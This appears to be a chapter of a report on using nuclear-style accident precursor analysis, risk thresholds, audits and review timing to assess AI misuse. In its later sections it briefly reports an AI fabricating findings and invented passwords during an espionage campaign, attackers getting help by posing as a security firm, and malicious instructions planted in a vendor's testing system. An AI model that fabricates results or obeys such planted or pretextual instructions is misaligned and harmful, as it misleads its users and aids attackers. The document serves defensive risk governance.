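5. **Review and publish.** A second analyst and a manager check the work. For a precursor, the plant then has 30 days to comment before the NRC publishes the analysis. Analysts also correct any errors that they have found in the plant model.

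The fourth step determines the class of the event. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives these limits:

| Probability of core damage, or increase in it | Class |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | Not a precursor |
| 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁴ | Precursor |
| 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | Important precursor |
| 10⁻³ (one in 1,000) or more | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress |

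Suppose one generator in the invented plant is broken for 90 days before anyone notices. Only one more generator then has to fail, so the chance of having no emergency power after a grid failure rises from one in 2,000 to one in 200. The yearly frequency of core damage from this sequence rises from 1.8 to 18 per million. Over 90 days, that adds about four in a million to the chance of core damage, which makes the fault a precursor even though the plant never lost grid power. Real faults of this kind are common. At North Anna 2 in Virginia, a generator problem that lasted 93 days in 2024 added between one in a million and one in 100,000.

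The lower limit for initiating events can be above one in a million. If losing two normal means of removing heat would by itself give a plant a higher core damage probability than that, the NRC uses the plant's probability as the limit. A transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana in March 2024 had a core damage probability of six in a million, below the plant's limit of 18 in a million, so the NRC did not count it as a precursor. The higher limit keeps analysts from spending time on relatively routine shutdowns.

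Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Reviewers dropped 141, and analysts studied the other 24 and identified nine as precursors. A tenth, which had no event report, came from inspectors' findings. None of the ten was classed as significant. As of 2024, the most recent significant precursor was at Davis-Besse in 2002, where acid had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel. This kind of damage was largely new, so experience with similar parts had given little warning.

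### The storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020, a severe windstorm disturbed the power supply to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa while it was running at 82% power. The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) calculated a core damage probability of 8 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 1,250. Both emergency generators had started, but the figure was high because they might have failed along with two cooling systems (NRC, 2021).

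The NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* notes that the emergency systems remained functional and that the agency found no violations. A programme that looked only for equipment failures or violations would have had little to record. The NRC still treated the event as one of the most serious of the decade and shared the lessons with other plants through a public webinar and a written notice.

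The full analysis took almost seven months. The NRC also has a procedure that should produce a first risk estimate within several days, so that it can decide how closely to inspect. In this case, the record includes a formal staff objection to that first evaluation. An AI developer could make a rough estimate in the first week and a better one later, and keep any disagreement on file with both.

### Combining industry data with one plant's record

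A single plant may go many years without the failures needed as data for its risk model. The IAEA lists several ways to estimate how often initiating events occur, including averages for frequent ones, expert opinion for rare ones, and Bayesian updating. The NRC's handbook on the subject, NUREG/CR-6823, uses the same gamma and beta distributions as the supplier example in the previous section. Analysts usually base the prior on data from all plants, then update it with the plant's own record.

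In an NRC training course, the industry prior for losses of grid power is Gamma(1.58, 43.96), measured in years of reactor operation. Its mean is the 0.036 a year used for the invented plant. Suppose that plant then loses grid power once in ten years of operation:

| Starting point | Prior | Mean after one loss in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Industry data at full weight | Gamma(1.58, 43.96) | 0.048 a year (once in 21 years) |
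| Industry average at low weight | Gamma(0.5, 13.9) | 0.063 a year (once in 16 years) |
| Jeffreys prior, with no industry data | Gamma(0.5, 0) | 0.15 a year (once in 7 years) |

Analysts can use the middle option when they trust the industry average but suspect that their plant is unusual. Even the full industry prior is given the weight of only 44 years of observation, although US reactors have run for thousands of years in total. The lower weight allows for real differences between plants, such as being on a coast prone to hurricanes.

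AI developers have no such prior. If several of them pooled their counts of attempted attacks and their tested detection rates, a company with three cases could rely less on its own experts' guess. The company would also need to know how much the developers differed, because that determines how much weight to give the pooled figure.

### Precursor analysis for AI misuse

Precursor analysis suits two kinds of AI evidence that a count of confirmed harms would miss. One is evidence that a safeguard was not working. Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for eleven months on its contractors' chats, and the company's search found no clearly concerning misuse. As with the broken generator, protection was missing for a known period, apparently without harm.

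A developer could estimate the added risk in the same way. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it expected one contractor every two years to seek help with a weapon. It puts the chance that such an attempt ends in mass casualties at one in 10,000 with classifiers and one in 1,000 without them. Over eleven months, the gap adds:

0.5 × 11/12 × (0.001 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0004

That is about one in 2,400. The developer could compare this figure with those for other lapses and decide which to investigate most thoroughly.

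The other kind of evidence is an attempt that someone stopped. Suppose a customer gets past the classifier while trying to make a pathogen, and investigators then close the account. The assessor treats the classifier as having failed and keeps the usual probabilities for everything else. If investigators miss 40% of such customers, and one in 1,000 of those missed would succeed in the laboratory, the conditional probability that a customer who gets past the classifier makes the pathogen is one in 2,500. A stopped attempt is almost no evidence about whether attackers can succeed (see the previous section), but it can show how much depended on the last safeguard.

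These figures would be far less reliable than the NRC's. Plants regularly test whether their generators start, whereas the one-in-1,000 estimate for laboratory success would be mostly expert judgement. A developer should therefore use the results to sort cases into broad classes, perhaps a factor of ten apart, rather than to make forecasts.

Sorting cases into even rough classes of severity would be better than just counting them. Of the 74 accident precursors at US plants between 2015 and 2024, two accounted for about 65% of the total risk. An AI developer that reported only its number of bans could easily report a low number in the year of its most dangerous case.

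### Where the comparison with AI fails

Jackson and colleagues point out that classical PRA assumes analysts can largely identify in advance how a system might fail. For AI, much of the difficulty lies in failures nobody has listed. The missing fires and the corrosion at Davis-Besse show that nuclear analysts have this problem too, but to a lesser degree. The NRC's review of the ten years to 2024 found no new ways for components to fail.

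Wisakanto and colleagues try to reduce the problem by having assessors work through a set list covering an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, its means of acting and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors trace how each item could lead to harm and place the risk in a band. They do not need the failure history that nuclear analysts rely on, and they consider harm to society as well as technical faults. Jackson and colleagues call the result "robust and defensible" as a basis for other kinds of risk modelling. The method makes omissions less likely, but a list of what a model can do may not include what criminals think of doing with it, so developers still need to check the list against cases of misuse.

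Nuclear plants also change slowly. Decades of data on a generator remain useful because the plant, or one much like it, is still running. A four-year interval between upgrades to a risk assessment would cover several generations of AI models, and some of the evidence would be out of date before the assessor finished using it.

A more basic difference is that attackers can respond to a fault. A broken generator does not make grid failures more frequent, so the NRC can multiply their usual rate by the length of the fault. But attackers who hear that a classifier is off may all try at once. If attempts in the contractor example rose from one every two years to five a year, the added risk would be ten times as high. The NRC does not use the precursor programme for deliberate attacks, and its reviewers leave out security-related reports.

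The NRC can also analyse precursors across the industry because plants must report many failures even when nobody is hurt. The EU Code does not require a separate report for a near miss, and the three US state laws leave out most failed attempts at misuse. Mandatory reporting of these cases would help, but it would still miss some. Nuclear plants usually don't have to report the failure of one component when a duplicate is still available, and analysts learned of one of the ten precursors in 2024 only through an inspection. To copy the programme, an AI regulator would need inspectors who could search developers' records for unreported cases.

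## Deciding what a revised estimate changes and recording it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defined its classes of accident precursor in advance, so it reports to Congress any event with a core damage probability of one in 1,000, regardless of what anyone at the agency prefers. An AI developer needs similar rules for what to do when it revises a risk estimate, and a record that lets others check whether it followed them.

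### What a review can change

A review can change the assessment, the model's safeguards, who may use the model, or nothing. One misuse case can lead to several of these changes.

| Outcome | Reason for it | In the payroll example |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The evidence fits the assumptions or is too weak to alter them | A victim's report describes an attack that the developer has already counted |
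| Corrected estimate | A parameter was wrong | Criminals attempt more attacks through suppliers than expected |
| New scenario | The threat model lacked the path | Investigators see an attack through a supplier for the first time |
| Moved threshold | Serious harm starts at a different level of capability than the developer thought | Unskilled criminals succeed with a model well below the threshold |
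| Stronger safeguards | The risk is too high, and a safeguard can lower it in time | A filter learns to recognise attempts to break into suppliers |
| Restricted access | Most of the risk comes from users or features that the developer can separate from the rest | Only vetted security firms keep the AI agents that the attackers used |
| Withdrawal | Nothing else will lower the risk enough, or soon enough | Attackers get around each new filter within days and pass vetting with stolen identities |

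A model reaching a threshold is not evidence that the threshold was set in the wrong place, so a developer should decide whether to loosen a threshold separately from any decision about a particular model.

Misuse evidence can also show that a model has already crossed a threshold. Jackson and colleagues compared company frameworks in January 2026. Amazon's critical cyber threshold was a model that would let a moderately skilled person, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking, find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. An investigator who caught such a person using a model to do this would have more direct evidence than most tests provide. Google's threshold referred to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and a revised estimate could be compared with it directly if "severe" were defined by a number. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds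 to be quantitative even when the estimates are uncertain, so that developers can tell when they are getting close.

### The supplier attacks against a limit

The previous sections estimated how often criminals attempt attacks through software suppliers. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success and each success causes $20 million of damage. Each attempt then adds $6 million of expected harm. The developer has decided to accept no more than $25 million of expected harm a year from this path, or about 4.2 attempts a year.

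| Evidence | Attempts a year | Expected yearly harm | Chance that the true rate is above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, before any cases | 2 | $12 million | 8% |
| Three cases in six months, if investigators notice every attempt | 3.33 | $20 million | 25% |
| The same three cases, if investigators notice 20% of attempts | 4.55 | $27 million | 52% |

The estimate exceeds the limit only after the correction for missed cases, so a developer that used its uncorrected count would leave the model unchanged.

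It helps to work out how wrong each input would have to be to reverse the decision. The estimate would fall back to $25 million if investigators noticed 40% of attempts, which is unlikely because the planted tests described earlier put the figure between about 12% and 29%. But it would also fall that far if the chance of success were 27.5% instead of 30%, and nobody can measure success that precisely. Staff who disagree about this decision should therefore focus on the success rate.

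### The mean, the exceedance probability and the margin

The last column of the table gives the exceedance probability, the chance that the true average rate of harm is above the limit. It does not predict what will happen in a particular year. Even if the $27 million estimate is sound, there is a 30% chance that no attack through a supplier succeeds in the next year.

The mean and the exceedance probability can lead to different decisions. If the developer acted whenever the exceedance probability passed 20%, it would act on the $20 million estimate too. A 5% threshold would have ruled out releasing the model, because the probability was already 8% under the prior. The threshold has to be consistent with the original decision to release.

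The mean accounts for how far the harm might exceed the limit. Take one risk with a 15% chance of costing $200 million a year and another with a 60% chance of costing $30 million, each costing nothing otherwise. Their means are $30 million and $18 million, but ranking them by exceedance probability alone would make the second seem four times worse. However, a few extreme guesses can dominate a mean, as they did in the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues. A reasonable compromise is to act if the mean is above the limit or the exceedance probability is above one in three. That rule would require action on both of these risks, but on only the last of the three estimates in the table.

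With a safety margin, the developer acts before the estimate reaches the limit. The EU Code requires a margin but does not set its size. If the margin were $7 million, the developer would act at $18 million, so even the uncorrected estimate of $20 million would have led it to act. The margin should cover what the calculation leaves out, such as losses that victims never report or the weeks it takes to build a filter. If the developer has already corrected the estimate for missed cases, it should not also widen the margin for them, because that would count the same uncertainty twice.

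### Rules written before the evidence arrives

By the time a new estimate reaches the executives, everyone in the room knows what each possible rule would cost. Someone who wants to avoid a restriction could propose a success rate of 27%, a heavier prior or a different measure of risk. Each proposal might be defensible by itself, which is why the developer should settle these points beforehand. For the supplier attacks, it might write:

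1. If the mean is above $25 million, or the exceedance probability is above one in three, add a safeguard within 30 days.
2. If the safeguard is late or fails its test, restrict access the next day.
3. Lift the safeguard or restriction only when expected harm without it has fallen to $20 million.

The gap between $25 million and $20 million keeps the developer from reversing its decision every time the estimate fluctuates. Suppose investigators find no more attempts for a year after the first three. The estimate would fall to about $23 million, and with a single limit of $25 million the developer would remove the safeguard. One new case in the following six months would raise the estimate to almost $26 million, and the developer would have to restore the safeguard. Under the third rule, the developer would need two years without a case before it could lift any safeguard.

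This arithmetic works only if investigators count blocked attempts and can still see the attackers as well as before. A year with little misuse may mean only that the restriction works. Before lifting it, the developer should check how many people still attempt misuse and have red-teamers test what would be possible without the restriction. Keeping it in place also hinders security staff, who use many of the same abilities to test their own systems, so every restriction should have a review date.

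Executives should use their judgement to override the rule when the calculation does not describe the case. A path that no threat model includes has no estimate to compare with a limit. A customer who nearly completes a biological weapon may barely change an average, but executives should still act. Anthropic used this kind of judgement in August when it raised its misalignment rating as a precaution.

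Overriding the rule to add safeguards should be easier than overriding it to avoid them. The risk officer could tighten safeguards alone, but leaving a model unrestricted despite the rule should require a board committee's approval, written reasons and a firm end date. The FAA did not set a firm end date for the 737 MAX. If executives keep overriding a rule in the same direction, the rule is probably wrong, and they should rewrite it openly.

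### The review record

A completed record for the supplier attacks could fit on one page:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence considered | Three attempts in six months; investigators found 10 of 50 planted test cases |
| Assumption tested | Criminals attempt about two attacks through suppliers a year |
| Old estimate | $12 million a year; 8% chance of being above the limit |
| New estimate | $27 million a year; 52% chance of being above the limit |
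| Decision | New filter by 10 October, or restricted access from 11 October |
| Dissent | One assessor puts the chance of success at 25%, which would give $23 million |
| Owner | Risk officer |
| Date | 10 September; next review by 10 March |

The dissent is worth recording briefly, even though it did not prevail. If only a quarter of later attempts succeed, the developer will know whose reasoning to revisit.

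Each record also needs a changelog entry giving the date, the change and the reason. Staff should add new estimates without overwriting old ones, so that readers can still judge the earlier forecasts. The changelog should include findings that led to no change, so that outsiders can tell which cases the assessors considered and dismissed and which ones nobody read.

### Three tests for an outside auditor

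The auditor should trace five cases from discovery to decision, picked at random from the original logs of closed accounts, complaints and outside tips. A list of completed reviews would omit cases that were lost before their review was finished. For each case, the auditor looks for the investigator's write-up, the comparison with the threat model, the decision and the date of each step.

A random sample of five cases will probably reveal a process that often loses them. If one case in five is lost, the sample has a 67% chance of including a lost one. If one in 20 is lost, the chance is only 23%, and the auditor would need to sample 59 cases to raise it to 95%. Finding no lost cases among five is therefore evidence against frequent losses, but occasional ones could easily be missed.

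An auditor can check past estimates by comparing the number of cases the developer should have detected with the number it did detect, since nobody sees the true number of attempts. The revised supplier estimate implies about one detected attempt in the next year. Under that estimate, there is less than a 2% chance that investigators would find three more within six months. If they did, the developer would have raised the estimate too little or misjudged what share of attempts it detects. One forecast proves little, but if a developer has published ten ranges that should each be right 90% of the time and only five contained the outcome, its assessors are overconfident. Revisions that nearly always go up suggest that the estimates at release are too low.

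To find overdue reviews, the auditor lists every event that should have started a review, when the review was due and when it was finished. The list should include promised safeguards and temporary exceptions, since reviewers can finish on time but the filter they ordered may never be added. The auditor should ask about repeated extensions just before a product launch.

### What the planned audits could check

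Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the accord: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it morally binding.

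The companies must also have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

It is unclear whether these auditors will look at misuse by customers. The accord covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Both the internal team and the board committee must see that the company fixes the problems it identifies, and an auditor could reasonably count a disproved assumption as such a problem and ask for the review record. But the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* emphasises controls that stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor hired to check only those controls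 might never look at misuse records. A company could remove this uncertainty by including its decision rules and review deadlines in the standards due in January.

The accord also does not define who may audit or what counts as independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers could mistake a favourable but narrow report for approval of the whole system. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the warning is sound. Payment is also a problem. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

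California's SB 813 addresses some of these gaps, but slowly. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, these organizations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must consider whether the organizations can assess the risks of a model "in operation", which could include comparing a developer's estimates with the misuse it has since found. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) explains that a companion law, AB 1405, sets standards for auditors' independence. From 2029, AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from conducting the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

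SB 813 does not require any developer to undergo an audit. The audits it defines examine the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, and no California law requires a developer to revise an estimate after misuse. An audit would therefore cover the three tests mainly where a developer has promised such reviews in its Framework, which SB 53 obliges it to follow. The verification organisations' annual reports to the legislature must describe their methods and funding but need not include their findings on each company. One reason for a developer to volunteer for an audit is that a court hearing a claim that its model caused harm may treat an audit that followed the recognised standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

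## Fitting evidence and reviews to model release schedules

Misuse evidence often takes months to reach a risk assessment, and in 2025 the leading developers released a new main model every two to four months on average. By the time an assessor uses the evidence, customers may have moved to a newer model, even if the developer completes every review on time.

### The stages of delay

The delay begins when someone starts to misuse a model. The developer then has to detect the misuse, investigate it, publish the case, use the case in an assessment and change a safeguard, though not always in that order. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives unusually clear dates for one case. A group the company links to the Chinese state used Claude Code, a programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

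| Stage | Date | Days after detection |
|---|---|---|
| The misuse begins | Not published | Unknown |
| Anthropic detects it | Mid-September 2025 | 0 |
| Investigators map the campaign and ban accounts | Late September 2025 | About 10 |
| Anthropic improves its classifiers | By 13 November 2025 | 59 at most |
| Anthropic publishes the case | 13 November 2025 | 59 |
| Anthropic publishes its first Risk Report | February 2026 | 139 to 166 |

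The count starts on 15 September. The February Risk Report was the first that could have used the case, but none of its threat models covered hacking. A system card for a new model came out earlier, on 24 November, but system cards mainly report test results.

The investigation took about 10 of the roughly 150 days between detection and the Risk Report, and most of the delay came after it ended. A faster investigation could therefore have saved little time.

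The time before detection is the hardest to measure. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences, and only their sustained activity eventually exposed them. Other cases give a minimum time before detection. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals who used one stolen API key for about three weeks. It also describes Russian state media using Claude to produce false claims about Moldova's president before the country's September 2025 election. The report covers only activity that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so at least two months passed between those claims and the disruption.

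### Five dated cases

| Case | Earliest dated event | Published | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking campaign that people directed closely | Anthropic identified it in June 2025 | 27 August 2025 | 58 to 87 days |
| Chinese espionage | Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | 59 days |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | The agency registered the domains in mid-2025 | 10 September 2026 | About 14 months |
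| Hacktivist attacks on European political organisations | The attacks took place in spring 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 102 to 193 days |
| Fake Russian research centre in Latin America | The operators used a fake official email address in May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 130 to 160 days |

The August date comes from Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in a malware research catalogue, and the September date from The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The May date is less certain. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it comes from claims in the operators' reports to an unknown superior, which they had reason to exaggerate.

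Two of the cases became public two to three months after detection. The other three became public between about three months and more than a year after the misuse or the preparations for it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's reporting had a similar delay. It published findings from the last quarter of 2025 on 12 February 2026, 43 to 134 days after the activity. Five months is therefore a plausible delay to use in an example, but these cases are too few to establish an average, and the companies chose which ones to publish.

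Publishing cases in batches adds to the delay. Anthropic's September report included activity disrupted as early as December and as late as August. A case closed on 1 December would have been published 283 days later, and one closed on 31 August ten days later. If cases arrive evenly, the average added delay is half the interval between reports, or about six weeks for a quarterly report and five months for one that appears every ten months.

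### How often companies report misuse and release models

| Publisher | Report dates | Days between reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27 August and 13 November 2025; 10 September 2026 | 78, 301 | 190 |
| OpenAI | 21 February, 5 June and 7 October 2025; 25 February, 10 June, 6 August, 25 August and 8 October 2026 | 104, 124, 141, 105, 57, 19, 44 | 85 |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | 5 November 2025; 12 February, 11 May, 8 September and 16 November 2026 | 99, 88, 120, 69 | 94 |

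A quarter lasts about 91 days, so Google's reports have been roughly quarterly since November 2025. CyberInsider calls the September report the "Q3 2026" tracker. But about nine months passed between Google's January 2025 report and the first report in the table.

OpenAI also reported about once a quarter on average, but its intervals became shorter. The first four averaged 119 days, and the last three, after the company moved to shorter reports, averaged 40. *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (Schneier, 2025) calls the June 2025 report annual, but quotes it as referring to "the three months since our last report". The actual gap was 104 days. Two of the dates come from press coverage. Storyboard18's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Chinese and Russian actors* (2025) gives 7 October, and TechRadar covered the Cambodian scams on 6 August, so OpenAI may have disclosed them slightly earlier.

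Anthropic published its general reports less often than quarterly. It also released a study of 832 banned accounts, which was public by 17 June 2026, when the law firm Mishcon de Reya discussed it in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Counting that study shortens the average interval between publications to about 126 days.

The next table covers the main general-purpose models released in roughly the year from February 2025, including experimental versions open to the public.

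| Developer | Main releases | Days between releases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February 2025), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 August), Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Opus 4.5 (24 November), Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 87, 75, 55, 56, 73 | 69 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (27 February 2025), o3 (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | 48, 113, 97, 29 | 72 |
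| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 February 2025), 2.5 Pro (25 March), 3 Pro (18 November), 3.1 Pro (19 February 2026) | 48, 238, 93 | 126 |

Release cycles are "months-long" on average, although OpenAI once released two main models within 29 days and Google once went almost eight months without releasing one. Counting smaller models shortens the average. Anthropic's falls to 58 days when Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, is included. Later in 2026, Anthropic published the system cards for Fable 5 and its successor 84 days apart.

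### How many models late the evidence arrives

Suppose someone misuses a model on the day of its release, the evidence takes D months to reach an assessment, and the developer releases a new main model every R months. By the time the evidence reaches the assessment, the developer will have released D/R successors, rounded down.

If evidence of misuse arrives five months after a model's release and the developer releases a new model every two months, D/R is 2.5. The first successor comes out in month two and the second in month four, so the second has been out for a month when the evidence arrives.

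| Delay | Release every month | Every two months | Every three months | Every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 months | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 months | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 months | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

These are best cases, because misuse often starts later. In the five-month example, if misuse starts a month or more after release, the third successor has already been released when the evidence arrives. If misuse is equally likely to start at any time before the next release, the average number of successors released by the time the evidence arrives is D/R, or 2.5.

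Cutting the delay from five months to three has the same effect in the table as releasing a model every three months instead of every two. Slower releases probably cost a developer with competitors more, although a pause such as the one Anthropic announced in November 2026 also gives investigators time to catch up.

In the espionage case, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 about two weeks after it detected the attackers, and Opus 4.5 eleven days after it published the case. If a reader took two weeks to act on the report, two main models had already come out since the detection.

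### What happens to the reviews

Evidence of misuse can arrive after the developer has replaced, and perhaps retired, the model involved. If the old model is still available, the evidence still applies to it, and attackers may prefer it if its safeguards are weaker. A developer that reviews only its newest model would miss this risk.

The newest model, meanwhile, starts without a record of misuse. In the supplier example, the developer's revised estimate was 4.55 attempts a year, of which investigators notice 20%, so they would detect an average of only 0.15 attempts in two months. Even if criminals misuse a new model as often as the last one, there is about an 86% chance that the developer will replace it before its investigators detect an attempt, so a clean record at that point is very weak evidence about the model's risk.

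A six-monthly review may also never take place. In the example, the model has three successors after six months, so the EU Code's six-month rule may no longer require an update. The developer must still carry out a full assessment before each release, but that assessment concerns the new model and can easily rely on new capability tests, leaving older misuse cases unreviewed.

The Code (Samwald et al.) requires each Model Report to outline how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future models may differ. If a developer releases a model every two months, that outline has to cover three further models, and the developer may barely have planned the last one.

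### Why the delay matters less than it appears

Publication dates overstate how long a company's own assessors have to wait for evidence. Anthropic's investigators understood the espionage campaign within about ten days, and the company was banning accounts and notifying victims during that time. By the time it published the case, it had also added the attack pattern to its wider controls. An assessor at Anthropic could have read the case in September, though none of this shows that one did. Assessors at other companies generally had to wait until it was published in November, unless Anthropic had told them privately.

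Attackers and their methods also outlast individual models. The espionage group relied overwhelmingly on open-source hacking tools and built its own software to connect them to Claude. An attacker with such a system could probably switch to a newer model without rebuilding the rest. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can download frameworks that reproduce it. Some influence operations reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. OpenAI also caught an operation, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier ban.

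Evidence about a model's weaknesses goes out of date sooner, which is why the discounts described earlier give less weight to evidence about success. During the espionage campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including passwords that did not work. The attackers had to check everything, which slowed them down. An assessor who assumed that newer models would make as many mistakes could badly underestimate the next campaign.

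Attackers' methods can change quickly too. Anthropic identified the hacking campaign, which people directed closely, and just three months later detected the espionage operation, in which people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

### Remedies and their costs

Research offers little help in choosing a remedy. Ziosi and colleagues left monitoring and review out of their survey of open problems to keep its scope manageable. A hypothetical timetable for the payroll attack can at least show which delays each remedy would remove.

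Suppose criminals start misusing a model on the day it is released. Investigators notice them in week 4 and understand the attack by week 6. The developer publishes the case in week 12, and an assessor considers it at a scheduled review in week 22, about five months after the misuse began. By then, two new models have come out, in weeks 9 and 18.

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
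| Short interim note | The assessor has the main facts in week 7 | Early facts may be wrong |
| Event-driven review | The assessor finishes a small review in week 9 | Some reviews prove unnecessary |
| Check before each release | Someone must consider the case in week 8 | The check may delay a launch |
| Standing threat model | One correction applies to every model | One mistake also affects every model |
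| Staged access | Fewer people can misuse the next model at first | Legitimate customers wait |
| Confidential sharing | Other developers learn of the case in week 6 instead of week 12 | Outsiders cannot check the claims |

None of these remedies shortens the four weeks before detection. Only better monitoring can do that.

An interim note is the easiest way to record evidence of misuse before the next release. It could fit on one page and state what happened, which assumption the misuse contradicts, which models' risk assessments rely on that assumption, and when a fuller review will finish. The EU Code's interim Model Report is similar, and must contain the developer's reasons for accepting the risk and any material changes in the wider risk landscape.

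Interim notes will contain mistakes. Anthropic announced the espionage campaign two months after detecting it, and still had to correct the announcement the next day. It had written that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, but they had actually made thousands of requests in total at their peak, often several per second. An assessor using the first figure would have greatly overestimated the speed of the attack. Each note therefore needs a version number, and whoever issues a correction should send it to everyone who received the original.

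In an **event-driven review**, the assessor goes further and revises the estimate. The workload depends on how many cases qualify. If 5% of Anthropic's 832 banned accounts had each triggered a separate review, there would have been about 42 in a year, or almost one a week. That would be manageable only if most reviews covered one assumption and took a few days. The sorting rules described earlier would keep routine cases out, and linked accounts should be covered by a single review.

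With a check before each release, a fast release schedule has the advantage of making checks more frequent. Anthropic averages 69 days between main models, so it would carry out about five checks a year, compared with two under a six-monthly calendar. An assessor would list every misuse finding that is still open and record for each whether the new model makes the attack easier, whether the improved safeguard is running on the new model and, if not, who has accepted the remaining risk.

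Everyone involved in a release wants to launch, so staff might close a finding in the last week because it would delay the launch, or leave a new one unrecorded until afterwards. The developer can reduce this temptation by letting the risk officer, not the product team, close findings. It also needs a rule for cases that arrive in the final days before launch. An ordinary case could go into an interim note after launch, but one that might contribute to severe harm should delay the release.

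With a **standing threat model**, the developer keeps one description of attackers, methods and targets for all its models. Each model has a short supplement on its capabilities, safeguards and users. When investigators discover the payroll attack, the assessor adds the attack path to the threat model once, and it appears in the assessment of every model on sale or in development. The EU Code allows a single Model Report for several models if readers cannot understand the risk assessment of one without the others.

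Someone has to maintain the shared part between launches, when there is no deadline. The supplements also need enough detail to show differences between models. A jailbreak that works on a two-year-old model may fail on the latest one, in which case a single rating for both would be wrong for at least one of them.

**Staged access** limits harm while developers wait for evidence of misuse, though it does not bring that evidence any sooner. The EU Code's examples of safeguards include giving access to vetted users first and expanding it gradually based on monitoring. A quiet first month is not enough reason to expand access. Criminals are less likely to be among the vetted users, so it is even weaker evidence than a quiet month for a model that everyone can use. The developer should expand access when red-teamers can no longer get past the safeguards easily and investigators find enough of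 the planted test cases.

Staged access restricts legitimate users, including security staff, so it is easiest to justify when a model is much more capable than the last one and hardest for a minor update. It stops working once a developer publishes the model's weights.

Confidential sharing matters most for attacks that spread between companies. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking criminal group stole AI keys from one AI vendor by planting malicious instructions in its automated testing system. The group then used similar techniques to attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. A private warning on the first day might have helped those companies, but a report published months later would have come too late.

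Fast warnings have to go out before investigators are sure of the facts, and each recipient makes a leak to the attackers more likely. A company could start by sharing only the attackers' method and the safeguard that failed. It should still publish the case later, because regulators and outside researchers may not receive the private warning. Without the published case, they cannot tell whether the companies that received the warning changed anything.
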